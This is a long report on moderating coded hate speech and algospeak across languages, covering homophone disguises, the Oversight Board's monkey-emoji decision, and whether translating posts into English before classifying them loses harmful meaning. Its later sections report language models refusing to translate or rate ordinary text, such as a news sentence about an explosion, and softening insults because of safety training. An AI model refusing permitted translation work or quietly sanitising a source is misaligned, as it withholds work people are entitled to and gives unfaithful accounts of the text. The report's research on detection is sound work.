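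VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right TikTok accounts that use emojis, numbers and symbols both to evade moderation and to mark who belongs to the group. CyberWell (2025), an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, lists "juice", "tiny hat" and a juice-box emoji among the codes used to attack Jews in English and Arabic posts. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so an English speaker can guess the meaning fairly easily, but the pun doesn't work in Arabic.

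Many uses of algospeak are innocent. *We are going to kill “unalive”* (Dash, 2026) explains that people write "unalive" on platforms where they think plain words for death will get a post suppressed, though sometimes no one has checked whether this is true. In *Sex, Censorship, and the Algorithim*, cutpriceguignol (2025) gives the examples "seggs" for sex and "grape" for rape, and complains that such words have limited conversations about sex and sexual assault. Algospeak is also used in politics and in other languages. *Algospeak, czyli jak uniknąć bana w social mediach* (Kasprzak, 2026), a Polish article filed under abortion and feminism, argues that people use more algospeak because of indiscriminate shadowbans, which reduce the visibility of someone's posts without telling them. A classifier that treated every disguised word as a sign of harm would therefore flag many people who are discussing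 suicide, assault or abortion.

### The trade-off between hiding and being understood

The more a writer alters a sentence, the less likely a program is to recognise it, but the fewer people can follow it. Fillies and colleagues model the share of readers who still understand as an S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, β is the amount at which half the readers understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Readers who share more background with the writer have a larger β. The probability that a classifier detects the post follows a similar curve with its own values.

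To test this, the researchers wrote 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one at five levels with seven techniques, producing 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item was misinformation and, separately, tried to restore the altered words. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and technique according to the paper's text, or 45 according to its table. Restoration fell significantly in 33 or 34.

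This supports the general trade-off, but the study used language models instead of human readers, so it doesn't measure how much people understand. The researchers made the alterations themselves and kept only sentences that GPT-4o had recognised as misinformation before any change. They did not test hate speech or any language other than English.

Translation can ease the writer's trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood, because it can make a post harder to detect while its readers still see the original.

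For example, suppose α is 2 for both curves, and the halfway points are β = 3 for readers and β = 2 for a classifier that reads the original. At d = 1, about 98% of readers understand the post, and the classifier has an 88% chance of detecting it. If translation lowers the classifier's halfway point to 0, that chance falls to 12%, while 98% of readers still understand the post. These numbers are invented, and the experiment involved no translation, so it can't be used to estimate the real shift.

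Fillies and colleagues also suggest that a model can flag an altered sentence because it looks abnormal, even if the model can't recover the original words. A fluent translation could remove that abnormality too.

### How translation hides the disguise

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a writer can replace an offensive word with a harmless one that readers will recognise by its sound. The examples below come from two studies of this practice, *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The last two examples are harmless wordplay.

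| Chinese text | Literal English | Meaning by sound |
|---|---|---|
| 辣鸡 | Spicy chicken | Rubbish |
| 这大厦避风了 | This building is sheltered from the wind | This idiot has gone crazy |
| 全价4万 | Full price 40,000 | Whole family dead |
| 我不李姐 | I'm not Miss Li | I don't understand |
| 88,下次见 | 88, see you next time | Bye-bye, see you next time |

A machine translator works from the written characters, so "spicy chicken" is the correct translation of what the person wrote. Chinese readers can hear the insult when they sound out the phrase, but the English translation doesn't preserve that sound. The buzzword "4000+" from *CIBuzzBench* works the same way, because it is read aloud as *sì qiān jiā*, which resembles the curse *sǐ quán jiā*.

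Common disguises are easier to translate. Ma and colleagues note that social media users write "spicy chicken" even more often than the word it replaces. A translation system trained on recent posts could learn that it means "rubbish", as it might learn any other slang, but it is much less likely to translate a new pun correctly.

Altered spellings cause a different problem, because the translator may copy the unfamiliar string unchanged, guess a word that looks similar, or leave it out. If the string is copied, the English reader can at least see that something is missing, but a guess or an omission can produce a sentence that looks ordinary. The Taiwanese insult that became "Monkey" was also spelled by sound, though its writer may not have been trying to evade anything.

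Machine translation usually leaves emojis unchanged, and the English classifier interprets them based on the posts it was trained on. This works if the emoji has the same meaning in both languages. But Chinese writers sometimes use a horse emoji for "mother", because *mǎ* (horse) sounds like *mā* (mother). In the English translation, an insult about someone's mother appears to be about a horse.

These codes can also cause false alarms. "88" sounds like "bye-bye" in Chinese, but neo-Nazis use it for "Heil Hitler". An English classifier that has learned the neo-Nazi code might flag a friendly goodbye.

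### Detecting and repairing Chinese sound substitutions

*ToxiCloakCN* (2024) tested disguised Chinese posts before the two studies above. It reported that replacing characters with homophones or emojis could make detectors label offensive sentences harmless, although regular users of Chinese social media would easily understand them. The replacements were artificial and generated by rules.

Guo and colleagues collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Each contained a sound-based substitution, and half were offensive. Three native speakers labelled the comments and agreed closely (0.815, where 1 is perfect). Seven language models then judged whether each comment was offensive.

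The table shows three of the models. "Reasoning first" means the prompt included an instruction to analyse the comment step by step before answering. "Pinyin added" means the model also received the comment in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, without tone marks.

| Model and prompt | Offensive comments caught (of 250) | False alarms (of 250) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
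| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 | 43.6% | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 93 | 6 | 37.2% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, pinyin added | 125 | 9 | 50.0% | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 | 52.4% | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 101 | 20 | 40.4% | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pinyin added | 145 | 39 | 58.0% | 0.668 |
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 | 54.4% | 0.672 |

The best-scoring model, o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.672 but missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments. All these models read the original Chinese, so translation did not cause the misses.

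Asking GPT-4o and Qwen to reason step by step made them miss more of the offensive comments. Both described the sentence about the sheltered building as an ordinary statement of fact. The prompt had warned that comments might contain homophones, but GPT-4o wrote that it found no offensive ones.

Pinyin helps because it makes the resemblance visible. Without tones, the building sentence and the insult are both written *zhe da sha bi feng le*. With pinyin added, GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and raised 3 more false alarms, while Qwen caught 14 more and raised 2 more.

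Guo and colleagues write that pinyin recovers much of the lost accuracy, but they report no results for undisguised versions of the comments, so the size of the loss is unknown. Even with pinyin, GPT-4o missed half of the offensive comments. The models they tested are outdated, and newer ones may do better.

Precision would also be lower on a platform where most wordplay is harmless. If 50 of every 1,000 comments with sound substitutions were offensive, GPT-4o with pinyin would catch 25 of them and raise about 34 false alarms, a precision of around 42%. Without pinyin, it would catch about 22 and raise about 23 false alarms.

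#### Restoring the disguised word

Ma and colleagues tried to restore the original wording. Their program first looks for strings of characters in the post that could sound like a word on a list of toxic terms. It ignores tone and allows for common dialect differences, such as confusing "n" with "l".

This produces many wrong matches. For example, 干净 ("clean") resembles 杠精 ("troll"). The program therefore uses a language model to test whether replacing each match with the toxic word makes the sentence more probable. If any replacement does, the program applies the one with the largest gain and checks the remaining matches again.

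On the artificial homophones from *ToxiCloakCN*, replacing every match without this check gave a character-level precision of 9.7%. The check raised precision to 90.4% but lowered recall from 77.8% to 64.1%. On a stricter measure, which requires the program to restore every disguised character in a sentence and change no others, the best version had an F1 of 70.0, compared with 16.0 for GPT-4o.

The test favoured the program because many of the disguises came from rules that, like the program, match characters by pinyin without tones. Real users can be more inventive. The program can restore only words on its list, which somebody has to keep up to date, and it doesn't handle emojis.

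In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the detector more robust to homophones and reported an improvement.

When posts are translated before they are classified, any repair based on sound has to happen before translation, because the English text no longer carries the Chinese sounds that pinyin records. If a program changes the Chinese for "spicy chicken" back to the Chinese word for "rubbish", an ordinary translator can convey the insult. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested whether an English classifier would catch more harmful posts after such a repair.

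### The Oversight Board's monkey emoji decision

On 10 February 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Its *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes failures in translation and language identification, as well as mistakes by reviewers.

The first post was a Facebook video from Brazil. It showed a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the two characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The video had more than 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

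The second was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland in which a person condemned teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter disagreed, hoped the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" on the street with "all the [monkey emojis]". Sixty-two people reported the comment.

Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. The classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless. It left the Irish comment alone because it could not confidently identify the language, which was English. The decision doesn't explain this failure, but the repeated emojis may have contributed, since they don't indicate which language the writer is using.

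The decision is not entirely consistent about what happened next. It says that Meta did not prioritise the users' reports for human review, but also that a fault in Meta's tools "prevented proper translation and case routing", so the Brazilian post went to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese for an initial assessment. It doesn't specify whether that reviewer saw a bad translation or none. Meta said it had since fixed the fault and that all reviews should now go to people with the relevant language and regional expertise.

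The users who reported the posts appealed, but human reviewers upheld the decision to leave both up. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the cases reached the Oversight Board. The company blamed the earlier decisions on ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emojis, and limitations in language and tools.

Better translation alone would probably not have been enough. The Irish comment needed no translation, and reviewers still passed it, even though Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey and banana emojis as possible comparisons between people and animals. In the Brazilian post, translating the text on the video would have helped identify the target. Someone who received only the caption would have seen just a monkey, whatever language they spoke.

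A ban on the monkey emoji would not work either. The Oversight Board examined the 150 public posts with the emoji that got the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. In most of them, the emoji accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or lighthearted pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users used it as an insult, while others used it to call out racism or to joke about themselves. However, the Board also cited a 2020 study of tweets sent to footballers in which 29% of the racially abusive posts took the form of emojis.

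#### The recommendations and Meta's reply

The Oversight Board found that both posts broke Meta's rule against dehumanising comparisons with animals. It made three recommendations, which Meta answered in April 2026 in an update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025).

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Audit the training data for hateful conduct and regularly add emoji examples in all languages, including new hateful uses | "Implementing in full" |
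| Coordinate existing efforts against hateful campaigns, including those that target people without naming them | "Work Meta already does", with no further updates |
| Monitor hateful emoji use before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup | "Implementing in full" |

Meta promised less in its first response than the response's label suggests. The Oversight Board had asked for detailed results of an audit and a list of improvements. Meta replied that its training data already included emojis across languages and that it generally updated the data every day. It said it would "consider how to share relevant insights" in a confidential update. Daily updates don't guarantee correctly labeled data, however, because reviewers' mistakes can become training data too.

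The Oversight Board also repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta give people a chance to reconsider and change a post that may break the rules.

### Meta's enforcement since January 2025

Before 7 January 2025, Meta's systems automatically detected and removed hateful posts. Meta told the Oversight Board that its systems can still detect such posts, but removals now depend on reports from users and from organisations it calls Trusted Partners. Meta may still remove posts without waiting for a report in countries in crisis or in response to high-risk trends. Its classifiers prioritise only explicit violations, to limit wrongful removals.

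User reports could help catch algospeak, because people who report a post have usually read the original and may understand a disguise that the classifier missed. But readers who agree with a hateful post are unlikely to report it, and a report achieves little if the reviewer sees a misleading translation. In the two emoji cases, 74 reports did not lead to removal.

Meta also said that it now uses large language models more widely as a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal. These models weren't used in the emoji cases. Checking flagged posts again can prevent wrongful removals, but it can't catch posts that were never flagged.

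In the first section's example of 1,000 posts, the system flagged 60 of the 100 harmful posts and 30 harmless ones. If a language model confirmed 57 of the flagged harmful posts and cleared 20 of the harmless ones, precision would rise from 67% to 85%, while recall would fall from 60% to 57%. The 40 harmful posts that the system missed would remain up.

Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Meta stated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas. Prevalence figures depend on somebody recognising the violations, so they could miss much of the material disguised with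 algospeak.

An outside study reached a less favourable conclusion about comments on US lawmakers. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that hateful comments aimed at them had risen from 6,900 to more than 30,000, which the study attributed to the reduction in proactive enforcement. The comments included open slurs, so the increase is weak evidence about algospeak or other languages.

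Meta plans to rely more on newer AI systems, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described as tools built on large language models. Meta says they can adapt to regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emojis, which are the main difficulties in the emoji decision. Its published evidence, the early results in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), covers scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but includes no figures for hate speech. Meta told the Oversight Board that the existing classifiers would keep working alongside the new systems and human reviewers for now.

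## Translators that soften or refuse abusive text

A translator can also weaken or withhold abuse that is plain in the original, whereas in most of the failures so far it didn't know what a word meant or took it literally. A crude insult may come out as a polite complaint, or a language model may refuse to translate it. General-purpose language models are particularly prone to this because companies train them to avoid producing offensive text.

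### Where the abuse goes missing

Machine translators soften abuse partly because the clean, formal training text described in the first section probably contains few insults paired with equally strong English ones.

Some sentence pairs in training data contain abuse on only one side. *ReSeTOX* (2023), which presents a method for removing unwanted abuse from translations, gives this imbalance as one reason translators add abuse that the source lacks. Pairs with abuse only in the source should teach a translator to leave it out. For instance, if subtitlers toned down the swearing in a film, a network trained on their English subtitles would learn the milder wording as the correct translation.

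Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid offensive output, is another cause. The model may avoid such output when asked to translate someone else's insult as well as when asked to write one. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* that safety filters in language models often sanitise offensive expressions.

Developers may also unintentionally favour smooth, standard language, because they compare systems using automatic quality scores. *Omnilingual MT* found that these scores are bad at detecting changes in register, or level of formality. In one example, a Swedish translation of a sentence beginning "Sorry man" left out "man". Human raters scored it very low, but the automatic scores were much higher than expected. A translation that dropped a slur from the end of a sentence might also score too high.

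### Deleted and added toxicity

*Omnilingual MT* defines deleted toxicity, the opposite of added toxicity, as a translation containing fewer toxic items than its source. This is broader than flattening, because a translation that drops one of three insults counts as deleted toxicity even though an English reader can still see the other two.

The paper calls both problems critical but measures only added toxicity because, in the researchers' experience, users find additions worse. Facebook's tool, for example, turned Xi Jinping's name into an obscenity.

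For a moderation system, a translation that removes toxicity is worse than one that adds it. Added toxicity can cause a false alarm, but a reviewer can correct that by checking the original. Removing toxicity lowers a harmful post's score, so it's likely that nobody will look at the post again.

Machine translation researchers have treated deleting abuse as a serious error before. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that included predicting which translations contained catastrophic errors. The competition's guidelines, *Critical error categories and examples*, counted it as an error if a translation introduced abuse, deleted it, changed it into different words or left it untranslated, but not if the translation kept abuse that was in the source.

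Later work concentrated on additions:

- *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presented Meta's translation system for 200 languages, stated that a general translator should be able to translate toxic language. Its safety work, however, aimed to prevent toxicity that the source didn't contain.
- *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) adopted the broader category of "deviation in toxicity" but studied the causes of added toxicity.
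- *ReSeTOX* calls deleted and added toxicity alike a significant mistake, but its method addresses only the added kind, which it reduced by 57%.
- *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) reported removing up to 95% of toxicity from speech translation.

Tools like the last one could make moderation worse. That tool relies on lists of toxic words, and the source-language list may lack a new slur even if the English list contains the equivalent. The tool could then flag a correct translation as added toxicity and remove the slur.

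#### How Omnilingual MT measured added toxicity

The researchers used OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier that covers 1,600 languages. It gives each text a raw score, which is higher for more toxic text. Because the classifier scores some languages higher than others, the researchers subtracted each language's average score on harmless sentences. They then calculated

Δ = corrected score of the translation − corrected score of the source.

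They flagged a translation if Δ was above a threshold and the classifier gave the translation a more than 20% probability of being toxic. If the corrected scores are 2 for a source and −1 for its translation, Δ is −3. That is a large drop in toxicity, but the rule doesn't catch it because it covers only increases.

The share of flagged translations into English ranged from 0.25% for Google's Gemma 3 to 1.10% for the older NLLB-200. *Omnilingual MT* concludes that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of source texts. The test can't support this, because the source sentences were deliberately non-toxic and so couldn't reveal whether a system softens or removes insults.

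Researchers could apply the same calculation to abusive posts and look for large negative values. The results would depend on how well OmniTOX works in the source language, and its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 across 30 languages. The method would also miss coded language that OmniTOX scores as harmless in the original, because the score could not drop in translation.

### When the model refuses to translate

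*Translate, then Detect* includes the most detailed experiment on refusals. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, translate posts from toxicity datasets in 17 languages into English. They then fine-tuned the same model on translation examples and repeated the test.

A program called Minos estimated the probability that each output was a refusal, and the researchers counted only those above 0.95, to limit false positives. Fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate in every language. The paper gives the rates for individual languages only in a chart. They evidently varied a lot, because the chart uses three scales to keep them legible.

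People then checked up to 5% of the flagged outputs for each dataset, with a minimum of 10. The paper reports results for five languages.

| Language | Flagged outputs that really were refusals | Same posts that the fine-tuned model translated |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 100% | 100% |
| German | 100% | 100% |
| Malayalam | 75% | 100% |
| Ukrainian | 70% | 100% |
| Levantine Arabic | 40% | 100% |

The paper's text describes the Ukrainian result as perfect, but its table gives 70%. For Levantine Arabic, most of the checked flags were wrong, so the automatic refusal rate was probably too high. People checked only outputs that Minos had flagged, so the check can't show how many refusals it missed.

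The last column shows that fine-tuning ended the refusals in this sample, but not whether the new translations kept the full force of the insults. The model may have softened some posts it had previously refused to translate, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

Fine-tuning also raised the AUC of the English classifier applied to the translations in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text online. In some low-resource languages, it made detection worse. It is hard to tell what these declines show about the translations, because in six of the seven languages with the least text, even the best combination of translator and classifier had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

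#### How often other models refused

In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) came across refusals while comparing translation systems for Czech, Polish, Slovak, Slovene and English. They tested each system on 997 general sentences in 20 translation directions, or 19,940 translations. Kara-Isitt and colleagues recorded refusals when five language models were each asked to translate about 4,560 texts from Urdu datasets into English.

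| Model | Material | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | General sentences | 109 | 0.55% |
| PaLM-2 | General sentences | 23 | 0.12% |
| GPT-4o | Urdu datasets | 23 | 0.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Urdu datasets | 2 | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Urdu datasets | 2 | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Urdu datasets | 2 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Urdu datasets | 0 | 0% |

Kot and colleagues checked all 132 refusals by hand and found that they involved subjects such as racial stereotyping, sexual content, manslaughter, drugs and explosives. Google Translate skipped none of these sentences. Refusals also depended on the target language. A model correctly translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" from English into Polish, but its filter blocked the Czech translation. A platform that translates into English therefore can't rely on refusal rates for translation into other languages.

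The Urdu datasets contained many abusive posts, so the low rates there are more surprising. The prompt may partly explain them. It told each model to act as a professional translator, preserve the tone and intensity, and "not soften or sanitise" the post. Llama 3.1 8B refused only twice with this prompt, while *Translate, then Detect* found refusals by a version of the same model common enough to call them a key risk. The two studies also used different languages and identified refusals differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that the prompt made the difference. All these models are now outdated, and newer ones may behave differently.

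Models can also refuse to assess a translation. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, asked models to rate English translations of emotional Chinese posts. Google Translate had turned one post's complaint about a biased football referee into "the referee is so black". A model declined to score the translation and objected to the language as potentially racist, without marking the error. Another refusal concerned a post about laundry detergent that ended with a swear word. If a developer used such ratings to select training data and discarded unrated sentences, the translator's training data would contain even less swearing.

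#### Why a refusal is easier to handle

When a model refuses to translate a post, the platform can send the post to someone who reads the language, but its system first has to detect the refusal by checking for empty outputs and apologies. If the system passes an apology to the English classifier as the translation, the classifier will probably score it as harmless. Removing every post that a model refuses to translate would be a mistake, because it would also remove news reports about explosions.

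A softened translation gives no sign that anything is missing. Suppose a translator refuses 5 of 1,000 harmful posts and softens another 50 so much that they look harmless. The platform can find the 5 refused posts and have people review them, but the 50 look like ordinary translations of harmless posts. The platform would measure a refusal rate of 0.5%, which doesn't include the 50 softened posts.

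### What researchers know about softening

Few studies have directly measured softening, especially by current language models translating into English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues told their models not to soften posts but didn't measure whether the instruction worked.

The closest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who used GPT-4o mini to translate Singlish posts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They gave the model up to 20 example translations that people had chosen for keeping the slang, tone and toxicity of the original. Annotators then rated 200 of the model's translations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they conveyed meaning and tone.

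| Target language | GPT-4o mini's translations | Human-approved reference translations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Annotators noted that the Tamil translations were often sanitised or emotionally flat even when the meaning was correct. They found softened insults and polite forms in place of rude ones, although the prompt included examples and asked for translations as toxic as the originals.

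The researchers didn't count the softened translations, and their ratings combine tone with meaning, so the low Tamil score doesn't show how often translations were softened. Only two people rated the Tamil translations. The researchers also point out that Tamil often lacks direct equivalents for the Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish, which may not apply in the same way to translation into English.

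People also soften abuse. Ge and colleagues report that the volunteers who helped choose and write the example translations came from public-sector organisations and were stricter about wording because they were sensitive to harmful content. For the final ratings, the researchers recruited university students because the students were more comfortable with colloquial language. If human translators tone down insults too, comparing machine translations with theirs can underestimate how much the machine softens the text.

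*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) gives a rough count for translation into English. Its error analysis links 61 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes on Spanish posts to regional slang or idioms that were "often softened" by Google Translate. The paper describes these as about 3% of the model's errors, but the figure is probably a share of the 2,039 posts in the test set, since 61 is almost exactly 3% of that total. "Often" doesn't specify how many of the 61 were softened, and the count excludes softened posts that the model still classified correctly.

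#### Why changes in classifier scores are not enough

A lower toxicity score after translation may not mean that the translator softened the text, because the classifier may work differently in the two languages. In *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, Roy, Suresh and colleagues ran the toxicity detector Perspective on Wikipedia comments and on their English translations. Perspective rated 38.4% of all the Portuguese comments toxic in the original but non-toxic in English.

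This apparently severe softening may mostly reflect the removal of false alarms. Measured against human labels, Perspective's precision on the original Portuguese comments was only 34%, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. In Russian, many verdicts changed in the other direction. Of 3,296 comments that Perspective had passed in the original, it flagged 636 in English. Some of these may have been false alarms, but others may have been toxic comments that it had missed in Russian.

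Dmonte, Satapara and colleagues (2025), in *On the effects of machine translation on offensive language detection*, built MT-Offense, a dataset of English posts with machine translations into Arabic, Hindi, Marathi, Sinhala and Spanish. Offensive-language classifiers did better on original text than on machine translations. They did better on translated posts when trained on translated posts rather than only on originals.

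The improvement after more training suggests that some of the abuse survived translation in unfamiliar wording that the classifiers could learn to recognise. However, the experiment doesn't separate softening from mistranslation, and it tested translation out of English, whereas moderation systems usually translate into English.

A better test would have people judge the strength of the abuse in both the original and the translation. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) uses a similar design to study how a language model paraphrases sensitive language. Linguists chose expressions about subjects such as race and sexual orientation, collected real sentences containing them, and had the model rewrite each sentence several times. Experts and automated systems then sorted the sentences by how sensitive they were. Replacing the paraphrases with English translations would show how often a translator makes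 an insult milder, as long as the people judging the originals know the language and its slang.

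## Does translating first catch more harm or less?

The case against translate-then-classify rests on three premises:

1. English translations lose coded meaning.
2. Systems that read the original language keep it.
3. The harm that platforms miss because of this loss outweighs the extra harm that English classifiers catch.

The examples in earlier sections leave little doubt that translation can lose coded meaning, but there is weaker support for concluding that platforms should not translate posts before classifying them. Classifiers that read the original often miss coded speech too, and in a comparison across 17 languages, translating first usually gave better results.

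### How often translation loses the meaning

Examples such as "Swedes" and "spicy chicken" show how a translation can lose a coded meaning, but not how often it happens. The error analysis by Chan and colleagues has the same limit. In one comment in mixed Tamil and English, the writer threatened to hit someone with a slipper. GPT-3.5 mistook the Tamil for "with a slipper" for a name and wrote "I need to talk to Serpala". In an Italian post, it translated *busone*, a slang word used to mock gay men, as "big bus". The researchers chose these examples from posts that GPT-3.5 had misclassified, so they give no estimate of f, the share of all harmful posts that translation makes look harmless.

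*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, a 2025 study of English, Spanish and Urdu tweets, attempts to count the errors linked to translation. It links ambiguous translations to about 20% of 126 misclassified Spanish tweets, but its results table shows 306 errors for the same model in Spanish, so the percentage is unreliable. In its examples, Google Translate turned the Spanish *hijo de puta* ("son of a bitch") into "jerk", and *¡Qué mierda de gente!* (roughly "What shitty people!") into "What bad people!" These are open insults that became milder, not coded expressions.

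The study doesn't show which route works better either, because the researchers did not compare a model's results on the original Spanish tweets with its results on English translations of the same tweets. They translated the tweets so that the whole collection existed in all three languages. Their best models reached an F1 of 0.87 in English, 0.85 in Spanish, 0.81 in Urdu and 0.88 on the three combined.

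The set-up also differed from ordinary moderation. People checked the translations of slang, which a platform could not do for every post. The cleaning step deleted emojis and numbers, which would remove codes such as "88". The paper is also inconsistent about whether the language models had seen the test tweets during training.

### What in-language classifiers keep

An in-language classifier receives a coded expression intact, but it still has to know what the expression means. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, tested this on 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet and marked whether any hatred was explicit or implicit. About 31% of the tweets were hateful. Implicit hatred contains no slurs or open statements of hatred and relies on devices such as sarcasm, metaphor or cultural references. This category is broader than coded speech,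 but the two overlap heavily.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models on 80% of the tweets and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Recall, all hateful tweets | Recall, implicit hate only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 79.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 77.7% | 5.0% |

Implicit tweets made up 7% of the hateful ones but about 31% of those that LLaMA-3 missed. The model missed almost all of the implicit tweets, about 6.7 of the 7 in every 100 hateful tweets. It therefore missed about 22 of every 100 hateful tweets in total, and caught about 84% of the explicit ones. One implicit tweet that it missed asked clerics "what colour rope do you prefer", a mock offer that amounts to a call to hang them.

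The percentages are rough because the test set contained only about 43 implicit tweets, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were implicit (0.51, where 1 is perfect). But sampling error is unlikely to explain a recall this close to zero.

This result weakens the case against translation. Even if a translator had destroyed the meaning of every implicit tweet, LLaMA-3's overall recall would have fallen by less than 0.3 percentage points, because the model caught almost none of those tweets in the original Persian.

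Larger models may keep more of the harmful meaning. In the *CIBuzzBench* test described earlier, models that read Chinese terms directly caught between 43% and 74% of the harmful ones. Bokaei and colleagues also tested GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Implicit tweets made up only 22% of its misses, but its overall recall was lower (68%), so the small share could reflect more missed explicit tweets rather than better detection of implicit ones. GPT-5 also flagged more harmless metaphors as hateful.

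#### Training in one language and testing in another

Training in the right language seems to help with some indirect speech. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on hate speech data in one language at a time and tested each version on 14 languages, without translating anything. They found similar patterns with two smaller Gemma models. The table shows some of the LLaMA results.

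| Test language | F1, trained on the same language | F1, trained on another language |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85 | 85 (Urdu) |
| Bengali | 79 | 79 (Urdu) |
| Persian | 80 | 79 (Indonesian) |
| French | 94 | 78 (English) |
| Spanish | 90 | 74 (English) |
| German | 90 | 69 (English) |
| Arabic | 91 | 38 (Chinese) |

Training on the test language usually gave the best result, though training on a related language sometimes worked equally well. Language similarity was the best predictor of success that the researchers measured, but its correlation of 0.46 leaves much unexplained, and Indonesian and Persian aren't related.

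Models trained in one language detected explicit hatred well in others, even distant ones. The Persian-trained model detected a French comment that combined a death wish with a racial slur. Hatred that depends on local knowledge was harder to detect. The Urdu-trained model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali-trained model detected. A Spanish-trained model struggled with a Chinese post that attacked women by recalling how the Yang family ruined a Tang emperor's reputation.

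An English classifier that reads translations has a similar disadvantage, because it learned what hatred looks like from another community's posts. Still, Bokaei and colleagues identified these differences by reading examples. They give no recall figure for implicit hate because only some of the 14 datasets label it.

#### In-language systems that learn from translations

A system that reads posts in the original language may still have been trained on translated ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two recent moderation models, PolyGuard (17 languages) and Qwen3Guard (119 languages). Much of the multilingual training data for such models is machine-translated English safety data. A model trained this way might learn a Swahili translation of "cosmopolitan" and never encounter *madoadoa* as a coded word. The paper also cites SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test of hate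 speech detection in Southeast Asian languages, which found persistent weaknesses on implicit hate.

### Results for 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* compared toxicity detection on translated text with detection on the original text, using ten existing datasets. The researchers paired four translation systems, plus a fine-tuned version of one of them, with publicly available toxicity classifiers. For each language, they compared the pairing with the highest AUC to the best classifier run on the original text.

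Some in-language classifiers were trained on posts from the same source as the test posts, marked "matching data" in the table, and the rest were trained on different data. Matching data is a considerable advantage, and most languages have no classifier trained this way.

| Language | In-language, other data | In-language, matching data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
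| Hebrew | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
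| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

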